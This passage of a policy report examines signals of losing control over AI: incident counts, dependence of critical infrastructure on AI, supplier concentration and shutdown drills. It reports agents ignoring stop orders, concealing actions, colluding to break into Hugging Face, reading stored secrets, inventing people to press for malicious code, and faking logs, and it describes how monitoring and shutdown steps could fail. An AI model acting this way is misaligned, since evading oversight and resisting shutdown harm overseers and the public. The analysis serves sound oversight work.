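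News coverage also misses most of what the Observatory looks for. Journalists favour stories with a human victim or a large loss, so they rarely report a coding agent that quietly widens its own permissions. When the Observatory's July figures did make the news, the OECD monitor filed the more than 300 cases as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 new records in the AI Incident Database for February to April 2026, some of them about earlier events. That is about a third of the number the Observatory found in roughly one month.

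### More use, more reporting or worse behaviour

A count of incidents can rise because people use AI more, because they report more of what goes wrong, or because the systems behave worse. In symbols,

count = U × r × p

where U is the amount of use, r is the number of incidents per unit of use, and p is the share of incidents that somebody notices, reports and classifies correctly. The count alone doesn't reveal which factor has changed. The made-up figures below show how misleading it can be.

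| | Agent sessions | Incidents per 10,000 sessions | Actual incidents | Share counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 4 | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Year 2 | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Year 3 | 10 million | 4 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |

Between the first and second years, incidents per session fall by half, yet the count of reported incidents rises more than sevenfold. In the third year the systems behave worse again and actual incidents double, but the reported count falls by a third because users have grown used to such behaviour and post about it less.

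Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for changes in reporting. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts expressing negative reactions to AI rose 1.3-fold. Incidents therefore became nearly three times as common relative to posts discussing possible scheming, which is good evidence that the increase was not just due to more discussion. But a threefold increase in the use of agents over the period could explain this on its own. Nine major releases of models or agent software fell within those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework involved in several of the incidents.

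Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate these explanations. Calculating a rate requires the number of interactions in which a system could have misbehaved but did not, and only the developers have that. They could report ignored instructions per thousand conversations, as Sharma and colleagues did for harmful reliance.

A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean people are safer, because the danger also depends on the total number of incidents. Suppose one incident in 10,000 can't be undone. The 400 incidents in the first year of the example would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of these, and the 2,000 in the second year about 18%, even though each session has become less risky. The rate is still useful for judging whether the systems are improving.

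### Whether incidents show control shrinking

A long list of contained incidents can be read as evidence that control is working, since someone noticed each one. Users who post a screenshot of a deleted folder have usually stopped the agent, and many can restore the folder from a backup. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident were far more capable, but they also stopped when the company intervened.

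Shaffer Shane and colleagues liken the incidents to near misses in aviation, which reveal weaknesses before a crash does. An agent that ignores a command to stop while sorting email might do the same while running part of a power network, where backups could not undo the damage. If such behaviour becomes more common as firms give agents more important work, the count could rise before anything irreversible happens. Shaffer Shane's team also concedes that many of the incidents, including the most damaging, could have happened because the systems misunderstood instructions. That matters for prediction, because better models should misunderstand less often, whereas a system that pursues its own goals would become more dangerous as it improved.

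A few incidents give more direct evidence of whether people can regain control. One coding agent published malicious software packages to a public registry and carried on after its user told it to stop. The user couldn't remove the packages because of login problems the agent had created. The agent in the gym case apologised but couldn't put the other person back on the waiting list. For every incident, the Observatory could record whether the first attempt to stop the system worked, how long that took, and whether anybody could undo the result. A rising share of failed attempts would be better evidence than a rising number of incidents, though it would still depend on which cases people post.

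Incident counts also miss gradual loss of control through dependence. If the AI at the electricity company described earlier never disobeyed, the company would add nothing to these counts, however dependent on the AI it became. Good behaviour might speed up that dependence, since firms are more willing to rely on a system that doesn't cause trouble.

### Lead time and gaming

The Observatory's software can find a post within minutes, whereas the incident databases may take days, weeks or months to add a report. Publication is slower, and the July total reached the press at the end of August. A more serious uncertainty is whether the count rises before people lose the ability to regain control, because nobody has yet shown that a rise in small incidents predicts a large one. The warning levels do little to resolve this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that systems may already be in use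 on a large scale by Level 4, and that AI systems act faster than people can respond. A warning would therefore have to come at Level 3 or earlier, where the criteria are loose enough that some readers would say they have already been met.

A capable system could also keep its incidents out of the count. The Observatory relies on users noticing an incident and posting a screenshot, so it catches agents that hide their actions badly. The count would fall if systems became better at concealment, just as it would if they became honest. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest watching for more sophisticated concealment, which might give some warning before users can no longer detect it, though that warning could be short. The lack of top scores isn't very reassuring, because a case scores 9 only if the system's behaviour is clearly covert and the evidence against it is nonetheless unambiguous.

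Firms would find the Observatory harder to game than their own reports because they don't write the posts. They could still lower the count by hiding agents' reasoning from users or by forbidding customers to share transcripts. Rivals or campaigners could raise it with doctored screenshots, although links to original chats are much harder to fake. The Observatory also depends on one platform, X, which belongs to the same business group as the developer of Grok, one of the systems in the data. Most of the posts come from software developers. Hospitals, government departments and companies bound by confidentiality appear much less often, although a failure to regain control would matter most there.

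Reports from AI companies would fill some of these gaps. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who works on the Observatory, has called on companies to disclose the incidents they detect, including minor ones and near misses, according to Arab48. But a company that searched its logs thoroughly would report more incidents than one that barely looked, and if regulators or customers took the higher count as a sign of worse systems, companies would have a reason to stop looking.

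## How far critical infrastructure depends on AI

Incident counts miss AI systems that behave well but could never be withdrawn, so investigators also have to ask what would happen to an essential service if it lost its AI. Most published figures show only how many organisations use AI at all, which is easier to measure.

### Use, reliance and dependence

An organisation uses AI if an AI system does some of its work. It relies on AI if it normally uses the system to do a job, and withdrawing the system would make the work slower, more expensive or worse, but to a degree the organisation could bear. It is dependent on AI if, like the electricity company described earlier, it has no substitute ready and so could not bear the effects of withdrawal.

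A hypothetical water company uses AI in 40 places to draft customer letters, forecast demand, look for leaks and schedule pump repairs. Staff still know the older method for each job. If the company dropped all 40 systems tomorrow, bills would go out late and more water would leak, but the taps would run. A second hypothetical company uses AI only at its treatment works, to adjust the chemical doses as the river changes. It has scrapped the old controller, and the chemists who could set doses by hand have retired. Finding and training new ones would take nine months, and its reservoirs hold two days' supply of treated water.

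| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that use AI | 40 | 1 |
| Longest time to restore a function without AI | 1 day | 9 months |
| Time the service can hold out meanwhile | 2 weeks | 2 days |
| Dependent on AI? | No | Yes |

A company depends on AI for an essential function if restoring that function without AI would take longer than the service can run without it. AI adoption surveys can rank companies in the wrong order of dependence because they measure only how much each company uses AI. Restoration time can also lengthen for years without any visible change in service. For example, a water company's water can be just as clean the day after its last chemist leaves, even though the company would now need longer to restore treatment without AI.

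### Evidence from the sectors

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) spent a year researching AI in American critical infrastructure for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. In *Load-Bearing*, they write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, and that a failure would do much more harm in some sectors than in others. A failed model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed AI-enabled control system at a utility might cut off power or water.

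They also argue that AI in turn depends on critical infrastructure, including data centres, power, water and telecommunications. Kolasky had earlier reported in HSToday's *From Code to Concrete* that developers in North America were building over 5,200 megawatts of new data-centre capacity in early 2025, and that the supply chain behind AI also includes undersea cables and chip factories in Asia and the United States. This dependence gives the people who run power stations and networks some leverage over AI, whether or not anyone has the authority to use it. But if a grid operator could not restore power without its AI, and the AI ran in a data centre on the same grid, a long blackout could disable the tool needed to end it. The operator would need separate power for the AI or a way to restart the grid without it.

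Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would increase reliance on it and leave people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. Other accounts suggest that this process is at an early stage in the power sector. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, wrote in Utility Dive that it expected AI to provide decision support for grid operators "in the next few years". HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes utilities that already use AI to balance loads and detect anomalies, and transport systems that use it to coordinate traffic. Neither account shows whether an operator could still do the job if the software stopped.

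Finance has the best figures of any sector. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms about AI in 2022 and 2024. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, calls these surveys among the richest public sources on the subject.

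| UK financial services | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI use cases that third parties implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Share of the top three among named model providers | 18% | 44% |

The firms rated about 16% of the third-party systems as highly material to their business. This implies that about 5% of all AI use cases in 2024 were both supplied from outside and highly material. That share is small, but the second water company had only one AI system, and the survey didn't ask how long a firm could manage without its AI. In Switzerland, over 90% of the firms that use AI had adopted chatbots from AI companies, and many smaller institutions got all their AI applications from outside suppliers.

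The Financial Stability Board concluded that financial firms still appeared to make limited use of generative AI in their critical operations. A month later, Oezcan (2025), a member of the board's secretariat, described the increased adoption of AI as "not yet transformational". However, the board cited a working paper that found ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volumes and price swings, which suggests that some investors had come to rely on the chatbot.

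No regulator appears to publish a comparable data series for power, water, health care or transport. The data are therefore worse for sectors where a failure could cut off water or electricity than for the one where, in the Carnegie paper's example, it might produce a false alarm. The paper's claim that AI is becoming essential to the grid may be right, but the public evidence for it is mostly about what utilities have installed.

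### Measures that need no shutdown

The surest way to find out whether a service can run without AI is to try it, as hospitals and utilities sometimes do in exercises, but trials are expensive and can disrupt the service. Four other measures need only records and interviews: which functions AI performs, how much time and money it would take to replace a supplier, how many staff can do the work manually, and how concentrated the suppliers are.

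An inventory of dependence on AI should start from the functions that society needs, and then record which of them AI performs. The United States already has a list of 55 national critical functions, identified by its cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*. For electricity, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025) combines a survey of AI uses in power transmission and distribution with an assessment of their consequences. The uses vary widely. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* mentions both dashboards that supplement industrial control systems and groups of AI agents that support decisions. An engineer can ignore a dashboard, so an inventory has to separate systems that inform people from systems that act.

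Operators may not know what to put in the inventory. Lee (2026) warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their operating environments. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The problem is still plausible, particularly where AI arrives as an update to software the operator already had.

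The time and cost of replacing a supplier come closest to measuring dependence. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that authorities evaluate in depth whether firms could find substitutes for their AI services. It suggests comparing the cost and performance of widely used services, partly from public rankings of language models. A ranking can show that an equally good model exists, but not how many months a bank would need to connect it to its systems and retest everything. Switching can be harder when a technology company sells the chips, cloud and model together, and is easier with models whose trained parameters are public, because a firm can run them on its own machines.

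A rival's model is an adequate substitute if an AI supplier raises its prices or goes bankrupt. But if the problem is a fault common to advanced models in general, the rival's model may have it too, and only a method without such models would work. A questionnaire should therefore ask how long restoration would take with another company's AI and how long with no AI.

Staff who can operate manually are easier to count, and changes in their number can give years of warning. A control-room post must be staffed 168 hours a week, which takes about five qualified people, allowing for holidays and illness. An electricity company that needs ten posts to run its network by hand therefore needs 50 people. If it has 70, loses six a year and trains nobody because the AI does the work, it will fall below 50 in a little over three years. If training takes two years, the company has to resume it within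 about 16 months, when it will still have 62 qualified people, so a warning triggered at 50 would come two years too late.

A count of qualified people can overstate how many are still competent. Someone who last balanced the network by hand six years ago may hold a valid certificate but no longer be able to do the job well, so the company should also report when each person last did it.

### Supplier concentration

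A substitute may be available when one company stops using its AI, but not when every company needs one in the same week. Supplier concentration affects how many services would lose their AI at the same time. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A market with a single supplier has the maximum score of 10,000.

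Suppose three AI suppliers serve a country's power companies, with shares of 50, 30 and 20%.

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

Dividing 3,800 by 10,000 gives 0.38, the chance that two customers picked at random have the same supplier. If the first two suppliers run their models on one company's cloud, they count as a single supplier with 80% of customers in a failure of that cloud.

80² + 20² = 6,400 + 400 = 6,800

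The chance that two customers share a point of failure rises to 68%, even though no customer has changed supplier. The worst single failure now affects 80% of the market, up from 50%. If all three suppliers bought chips from one manufacturer, the concentration score for chips would be 10,000. That matters less from day to day, because chips already installed keep working if deliveries stop.

The index therefore depends on which layer investigators examine. The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain for generative AI into hardware, computing infrastructure, training data, models and applications, and considers the market for specialised chips the most concentrated. In the 2024 British survey, the top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. The survey results don't give each company's share, but the index would be about 1,900 if the three were equal,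 and could reach about 5,600 if one of them had nearly all of the three-quarters. The 44% share of the top three model providers implies an index of between roughly 650 and 1,900. On almost any split, the cloud market was more concentrated than the model market. These are rough limits, because the figure for models counts how often firms named a provider, not how much they used it.

The index also does not measure how hard suppliers are to replace. A market with one supplier scores 10,000 even if every customer could switch within an hour, while a market with 50 equal-sized suppliers scores 200 even if every customer is locked into its own. The Financial Stability Board therefore lists indicators of concentration alongside indicators of how much the services matter.

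| Indicator | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI applications from third parties | How far firms use outside suppliers | Whether the applications matter |
| Registers of critical AI services and their providers | Which failures would hurt | How long a replacement would take |
| Critical services that rest on one provider or closely connected ones | Shared points of failure | Fallbacks that firms keep |
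| Systemically important institutions whose critical operations use third-party AI | How far a failure could spread | Smaller firms that fail together |

Nothing in these indicators is specific to banks. An energy regulator could count the regional grids whose balancing software runs on a single cloud.

Concentration also has an advantage for regaining control. If three companies run most of the AI in a country, a government that wanted to halt it would need to reach only those three. But halting even one would remove AI from many hospitals and power companies at once, which makes the order harder to give. A single attack on the chain of AI services could also spread across several industries, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). When Anthropic's Claude failed worldwide on 2 June 2026, customer-support systems and data processing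 stopped at firms that had no alternative, according to *Claude outage, June 2026* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Thoughtworks.

### The comparison with electricity

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, predicts that society will become unable to remove AI without risking collapse. It argues that once AI-managed operations set the pace of business, firms would need more AI to keep up. As the economy became more complex, people would hand over more critical decisions and lose the skills they would need to take them back. The paper compares the result to power grids, "which cannot be shut off without immense costs", and concludes that the cost of switching off AI will keep rising.

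Rich countries have been unable to do without electricity for generations, and few people think those countries have lost control of it. If irreversible dependence on electricity is safe, irreversible dependence on AI might be too.

This reply is partly right, because a country that cannot stop using electricity can still close a power station, build a different kind, change the owner or redirect the supply. People can likewise regain control over AI by replacing or redirecting it, as well as by stopping it. Even if Hendrycks and his co-authors are correct that switching everything off is not a realistic option, people might still replace systems one at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki list such options for replacement among the things that keep delegation from becoming permanent disempowerment.

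Dependence on electricity is safe largely because people have prepared for its failure. Hospitals keep generators, grid operators hold capacity in reserve, and engineers know how to restart a network. Even so, it is not completely safe. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that damaged power transformers can take years to replace, far longer than a city could hold out without electricity. The comparison with electricity therefore supports having fallbacks for AI.

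There are also several differences between the two technologies.

- A power station doesn't behave differently during an inspection, as some AI systems do, so a good record under observation is weaker evidence about AI.
- A power cut is obvious, whereas an AI system can go on working while its decisions are wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a US advocacy group, warns that services could appear to perform well while malicious code spreads through the infrastructure beneath them.
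- AI may fail when people need it most. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that systems designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises beyond their training assumptions. They recommend limits on the autonomy of AI in infrastructure, with the form of human oversight set by the risk and complexity of the task.
- Electricity powered the tools of people who still ran the water works. AI can replace those people, who are also the ones who would have to take over if it failed.

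The last difference is the most serious, because it removes the safeguards that made dependence on electricity tolerable. It is also the one people can most easily prevent, by continuing to train and pay operators they seldom need. Competition discourages this, since a company that keeps 50 idle engineers has higher costs than one that doesn't. Where a regulator sets prices, it can allow for the expense, but elsewhere a law would probably have to require companies to keep these operators.

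Pendleton and colleagues want remedies now because, as companies build AI into infrastructure, reversing course will become difficult and prohibitively costly. This is a more modest claim than irreversibility. Their precedent is the internet, which utilities began connecting to their systems in the 1990s and which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. The precedent supports the view that fixing a design late is expensive, but not that it is impossible, since utilities still run their networks and have kept adding defences for thirty years. Replacement costs could show whether AI is following the same course. If utilities estimated each year what it would cost to remove each AI system, and that cost rose much faster than their other costs, there would be direct evidence for the Carnegie argument and some idea of how much time was left.

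### Collecting the figures in time

Financial supervisors could start measuring dependence on AI now, because they already have the right to question the firms they supervise. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on AI adoption, but less than half did so every year, and none did so more often. Just over half of the supervisors that collected data published the combined results.

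Dependence on AI would be harder to measure in other sectors. In the United States, private companies make up 80% of the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, according to OpenMined, so the government doesn't hold the records. ARI wants the government to designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector, and wants companies and the state to share more information with each other. That could give one agency a view across industries, and SC Media reports that ARI would choose CISA. It also foresees bureaucratic difficulties, because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

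Firms could skew most of these figures without lying. The few authorities that ask how critical an AI system is mostly accept the firm's own assessment, and a firm may expect more questions if it answers "highly material". Some firms that modify an outside company's model report it as third-party, while others report it as their own. A utility could count retired engineers on a contact list as staff who can run its systems by hand, or name a fallback that exists only in written procedures. Voluntary surveys add another bias because the firms with the most to hide can decline to take part.

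Supervisors could check some of financial firms' survey answers against information from AI suppliers, which these surveys generally leave out. A cloud company knows which of its customers run which systems, so a regulator with both lists could look for dependencies that one side had omitted. This might need new legal powers, because many suppliers fall outside financial supervision. To check claims about staff, an inspector could ask for names and the date of each person's last manual shift, which are harder to exaggerate than a total.

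The British surveys were two years apart. If publishing a result, deciding and acting takes another six months, as assumed earlier, the response to a change that began just after one survey would come 30 months later. The share of use cases from third parties nearly doubled between the surveys, and at that rate would grow 2.3-fold in 30 months. The share of the top three model providers would grow about threefold. To respond in time, a regulator would have to set its alarms at about 44% of the danger level for the first share and 33% for the second, if it knew those levels. Two surveys are a weak basis for a growth rate, and no share can pass 100%. But both shares grew far more slowly than AI capabilities, which double every four months, and this suggests that a survey every six months could be frequent enough to monitor dependence.

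Data can be collected often if the questions are simple. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services, and publishes the answers every two weeks. It could also ask how many days they could keep going without AI, and whether they had ever tried. Most firms would be guessing, but a steady fall in the number of days would be worth investigating. Regulators could start counting utility staff who can run systems manually even sooner, by requesting existing payroll and training records every quarter.

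## Tests of whether AI systems can be shut down

Staff records can show whether a company could manage without its AI, but only a trial or an emergency can show whether the AI would stop if ordered to. A shutdown test that checks only whether a switch works misses most of what can go wrong.

### What a shutdown test measures

A complete test records how long people take to notice a problem, how long they take to decide to intervene, how long the system takes to stop, and what keeps running after the order to stop. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives an example of activity continuing after such an order in an imaginary military logistics system. An operator finds that the system's data are unreliable and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, so a test that relied only on the screen would record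 a pass. But another agent, to which the system had delegated some of the work, keeps issuing changes through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

The article proposes a standard for defence organisations. Accountable people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain any consequential action outside the system's authorised scope, within the time the mission requires. Put as an inequality, the standard is

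time to notice + time to decide + time to stop + time to confirm < time until unacceptable harm

This resembles the timing condition for indicators, but the delays are minutes or hours instead of months. The time available to respond depends on the task. A doubtful administrative recommendation may leave days for review, while a hazardous command to industrial machinery may leave seconds. Where events move faster than people can act, people have to set limits beforehand and enforce them with mechanisms the AI can't change.

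An average shutdown time can hide a failure to meet this standard. Suppose a company has 15 minutes to stop a system and runs 20 drills. Nineteen take two minutes and one takes three hours. The average is about 11 minutes, which is within the limit, but one of the 20 shutdowns would have come far too late in a real emergency. Companies should therefore report their slowest drills as well as the average.

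The article also separates three findings that people easily confuse. A boundary violation means that a system exceeded its authority. A control failure means that people could not contain it in time. Control is unverified when the evidence is missing or unreliable, in which case the article argues that the organisation should reduce the system's permissions until it has shown that it can enforce them.

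The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Kiteworks had forecast 60%. It sells data-security products, so it benefits from alarming results, and its respondents may not be typical. But the question is useful because it covers whether anyone has tested the capability, not just whether the organisation believes it has one.

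Confirming that a system has stopped includes checking the work it has already passed on. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so staff have to find out whether it is pending, has completed or can still be stopped. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advised in guidance published in August 2026 that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, as well as end the agents' own processes.

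### Stand-down drills for groups of agents

An AI agent that acknowledges an order to stop may still have access to files, accounts and tools through its harness, the software that connects the model to them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* therefore recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. It also recommends that organisations, especially those in national security and critical infrastructure, give agents no system access until they pass.

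A shutdown drill has to cover agents working together, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's investigation found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Size alone makes a group of AI agents harder to stop. If each agent obeys a stop order 99.9% of the time and failures are unrelated, a single agent would almost certainly pass a drill. With 700 agents, the chance that all of them stop is 0.999^700, or about 50%. Communication could make matters worse, because an agent that keeps running could pass work or credentials to others that start later.

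### Six steps from monitoring to cutting the power

If an AI system's operator can't stop it, other people may have to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, ranks the possible responses from the most precise and cheapest to the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
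| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
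| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Network companies, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Officials must reach many private firms, one missed connection is enough to fail, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Agents have already tested the lower steps. Colgan and colleagues cite signs that agents can evade monitoring during tests, and cases where agents obtained and used credentials their operators did not know about.

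The paper focuses on a moderately dangerous case, because legal obstacles might quickly give way in an emergency that threatened civilisation. In its scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. The developer can't intervene because its licence gives it no control over the adapted agent or the machines. The firm notices nothing wrong because the agent gives it falsified logs.

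Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough in such a case. If the firms involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court, and cutting grid power would be "at best a weak backstop". Officials would face legal and institutional uncertainties, and they might struggle to find the building, since running a model takes far less computing power than training one and can be done at many smaller, less visible sites. Even a lawful disconnection might achieve little, because data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

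The finding applies only to US authorities and to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Cutting the power is unlikely to work against agents that can, according to the paper. The paper identifies the gaps but doesn't estimate how many days each route would take, and nobody appears to have measured that.

Governments can create legal powers to disconnect data centres, as Texas did in 2025. A state law lets the grid operator cut them off in emergencies (O'Donovan, *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*). Lawmakers passed it to prevent a repeat of the blackouts during the 2021 winter storm, in which more than 200 people died. It is unclear whether the law would apply to an escaped AI system, since that is not a shortage of electricity. A data centre could also switch to its own generators, which would relieve the grid as the law intends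 but leave any AI there running.

Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could cause several of the six steps to fail at once, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown and compromising the computers that would carry it out. If each step had a one in five chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, all six would fail about once in 15,600 emergencies. If a system made all six fail together in just one emergency in 50, the chance of total failure would be at least 2%, over 300 times higher. A drill that tests each step separately can't detect this risk. Testing step 4 on the assumption that steps 1 to 3 have already failed would be more informative.

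### The Hugging Face incident as an unplanned test

The Hugging Face incident provided data on every part of a shutdown test, although nobody planned it as one. The following dates are from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
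| 5 July | A second alert. Staff take the affected internal service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation runs |
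| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work involving the model family has stopped |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which it had since found |

The alert that led OpenAI to act came eight days after the intrusion began, or ten days after Hugging Face's own starting date of 9 July, which Fortune (2026) reported. By then the intrusion had been over for six days. The shutdown protected OpenAI's own systems, which agents were still attacking, but came too late to stop the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the company had detected and responded to the intrusion earlier that week.

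After the 27 June alert, staff correctly identified where the activity came from but wrongly chose to let it continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not realize how significant the agents' communication with one another was. It has since promised to clarify who has the right to pause or end such activity.

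On 19 July, five and a half hours passed before the decision was made and responders began stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. They also solved one of the evaluation's challenges, three minutes before responders began. In the earlier intrusion, according to Fortune's figures, agents took about 17,600 actions over four to five days, or roughly 150 to 180 an hour, although most failed. At that rate, agents could take 800 to 1,000 actions in five and a half hours.

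OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most severe monitoring alerts. It now says staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, Gulf News reports. The 27 June alert was not false, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had put the alert in that category. The company also wants to develop "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These would almost eliminate the time needed to decide, but they would rely on an AI monitor to recognise the problem.

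### The UK institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own unplanned shutdown test a few days later and stopped its agents much faster. According to its *Incident Report*, published in August, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the exercise's scope, aimed at real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval, but a human maintainer refused.

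This activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The shutdown was fast, but the earliest actions had gone unnoticed for up to three days because AISI had no live monitoring of the runs, and its general security monitoring picked up the traffic only after the event. AISI is now introducing live monitoring.

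AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents had not escaped. The institute found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Isolating the machines also didn't remove everything the agents had made. AISI later worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, to delete what the agents had left there. During the exercise, later agents had found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left. A shutdown test that counts only running processes would miss what agents leave behind.

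In both incidents, it took days to notice the problem but only hours to stop it. Two events are too few to establish a pattern, and both happened during evaluations with reduced safeguards. Still, they suggest that a drill that starts with the order to stop leaves out the longer part of the delay, which is the time it takes to notice the problem.

### Private exercises

AI companies rehearse crises but do not publish the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been working through scenarios in which an AI system damages financial services, telecommunications, power or water, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which cites Axios. OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not regard them as inevitable. The planning reportedly includes how to brief Congress after a major incident.

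Discussions of this kind can help people decide faster, since participants learn whom to call and who has authority. The discussions don't measure how quickly a system would stop. Without published results, outsiders also can't tell whether the companies are getting faster or slower.

### Kill-switch laws and guidance

The most detailed legal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress. It would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a serious incident. The company would have to confirm that it had complied, and the government would verify this by audit, inspection or other means. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million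 a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

The bill would provide little regular evidence of whether AI systems can be shut down. It requires companies to have a shutdown capability but not to practise using it, and the government would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. The bill also counts an incident only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face incident began in a structured test, so lawyers could argue about whether the law would have covered it. The text is dated 13 July, before the intrusion became public, which may explain the exclusion.

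The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, although the government could change that definition. It would probably not cover the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario. It would cover the developer, but the developer would have no control over the agent. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

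Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July, according to U.S. Congress records. By 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu, newly elected to the Democratic leadership, wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Passage would still be difficult. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry and that the accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary.

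Other governments have mostly asked for advice or offered it. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline refers to systems created in the United States, which a British kill switch might not reach. Hindustan Times reports that India's central bank has proposed rules for the firms it regulates. The other entries in the table come from ITPro and Gulf News.

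| Measure | What it would do | Latest reported status |
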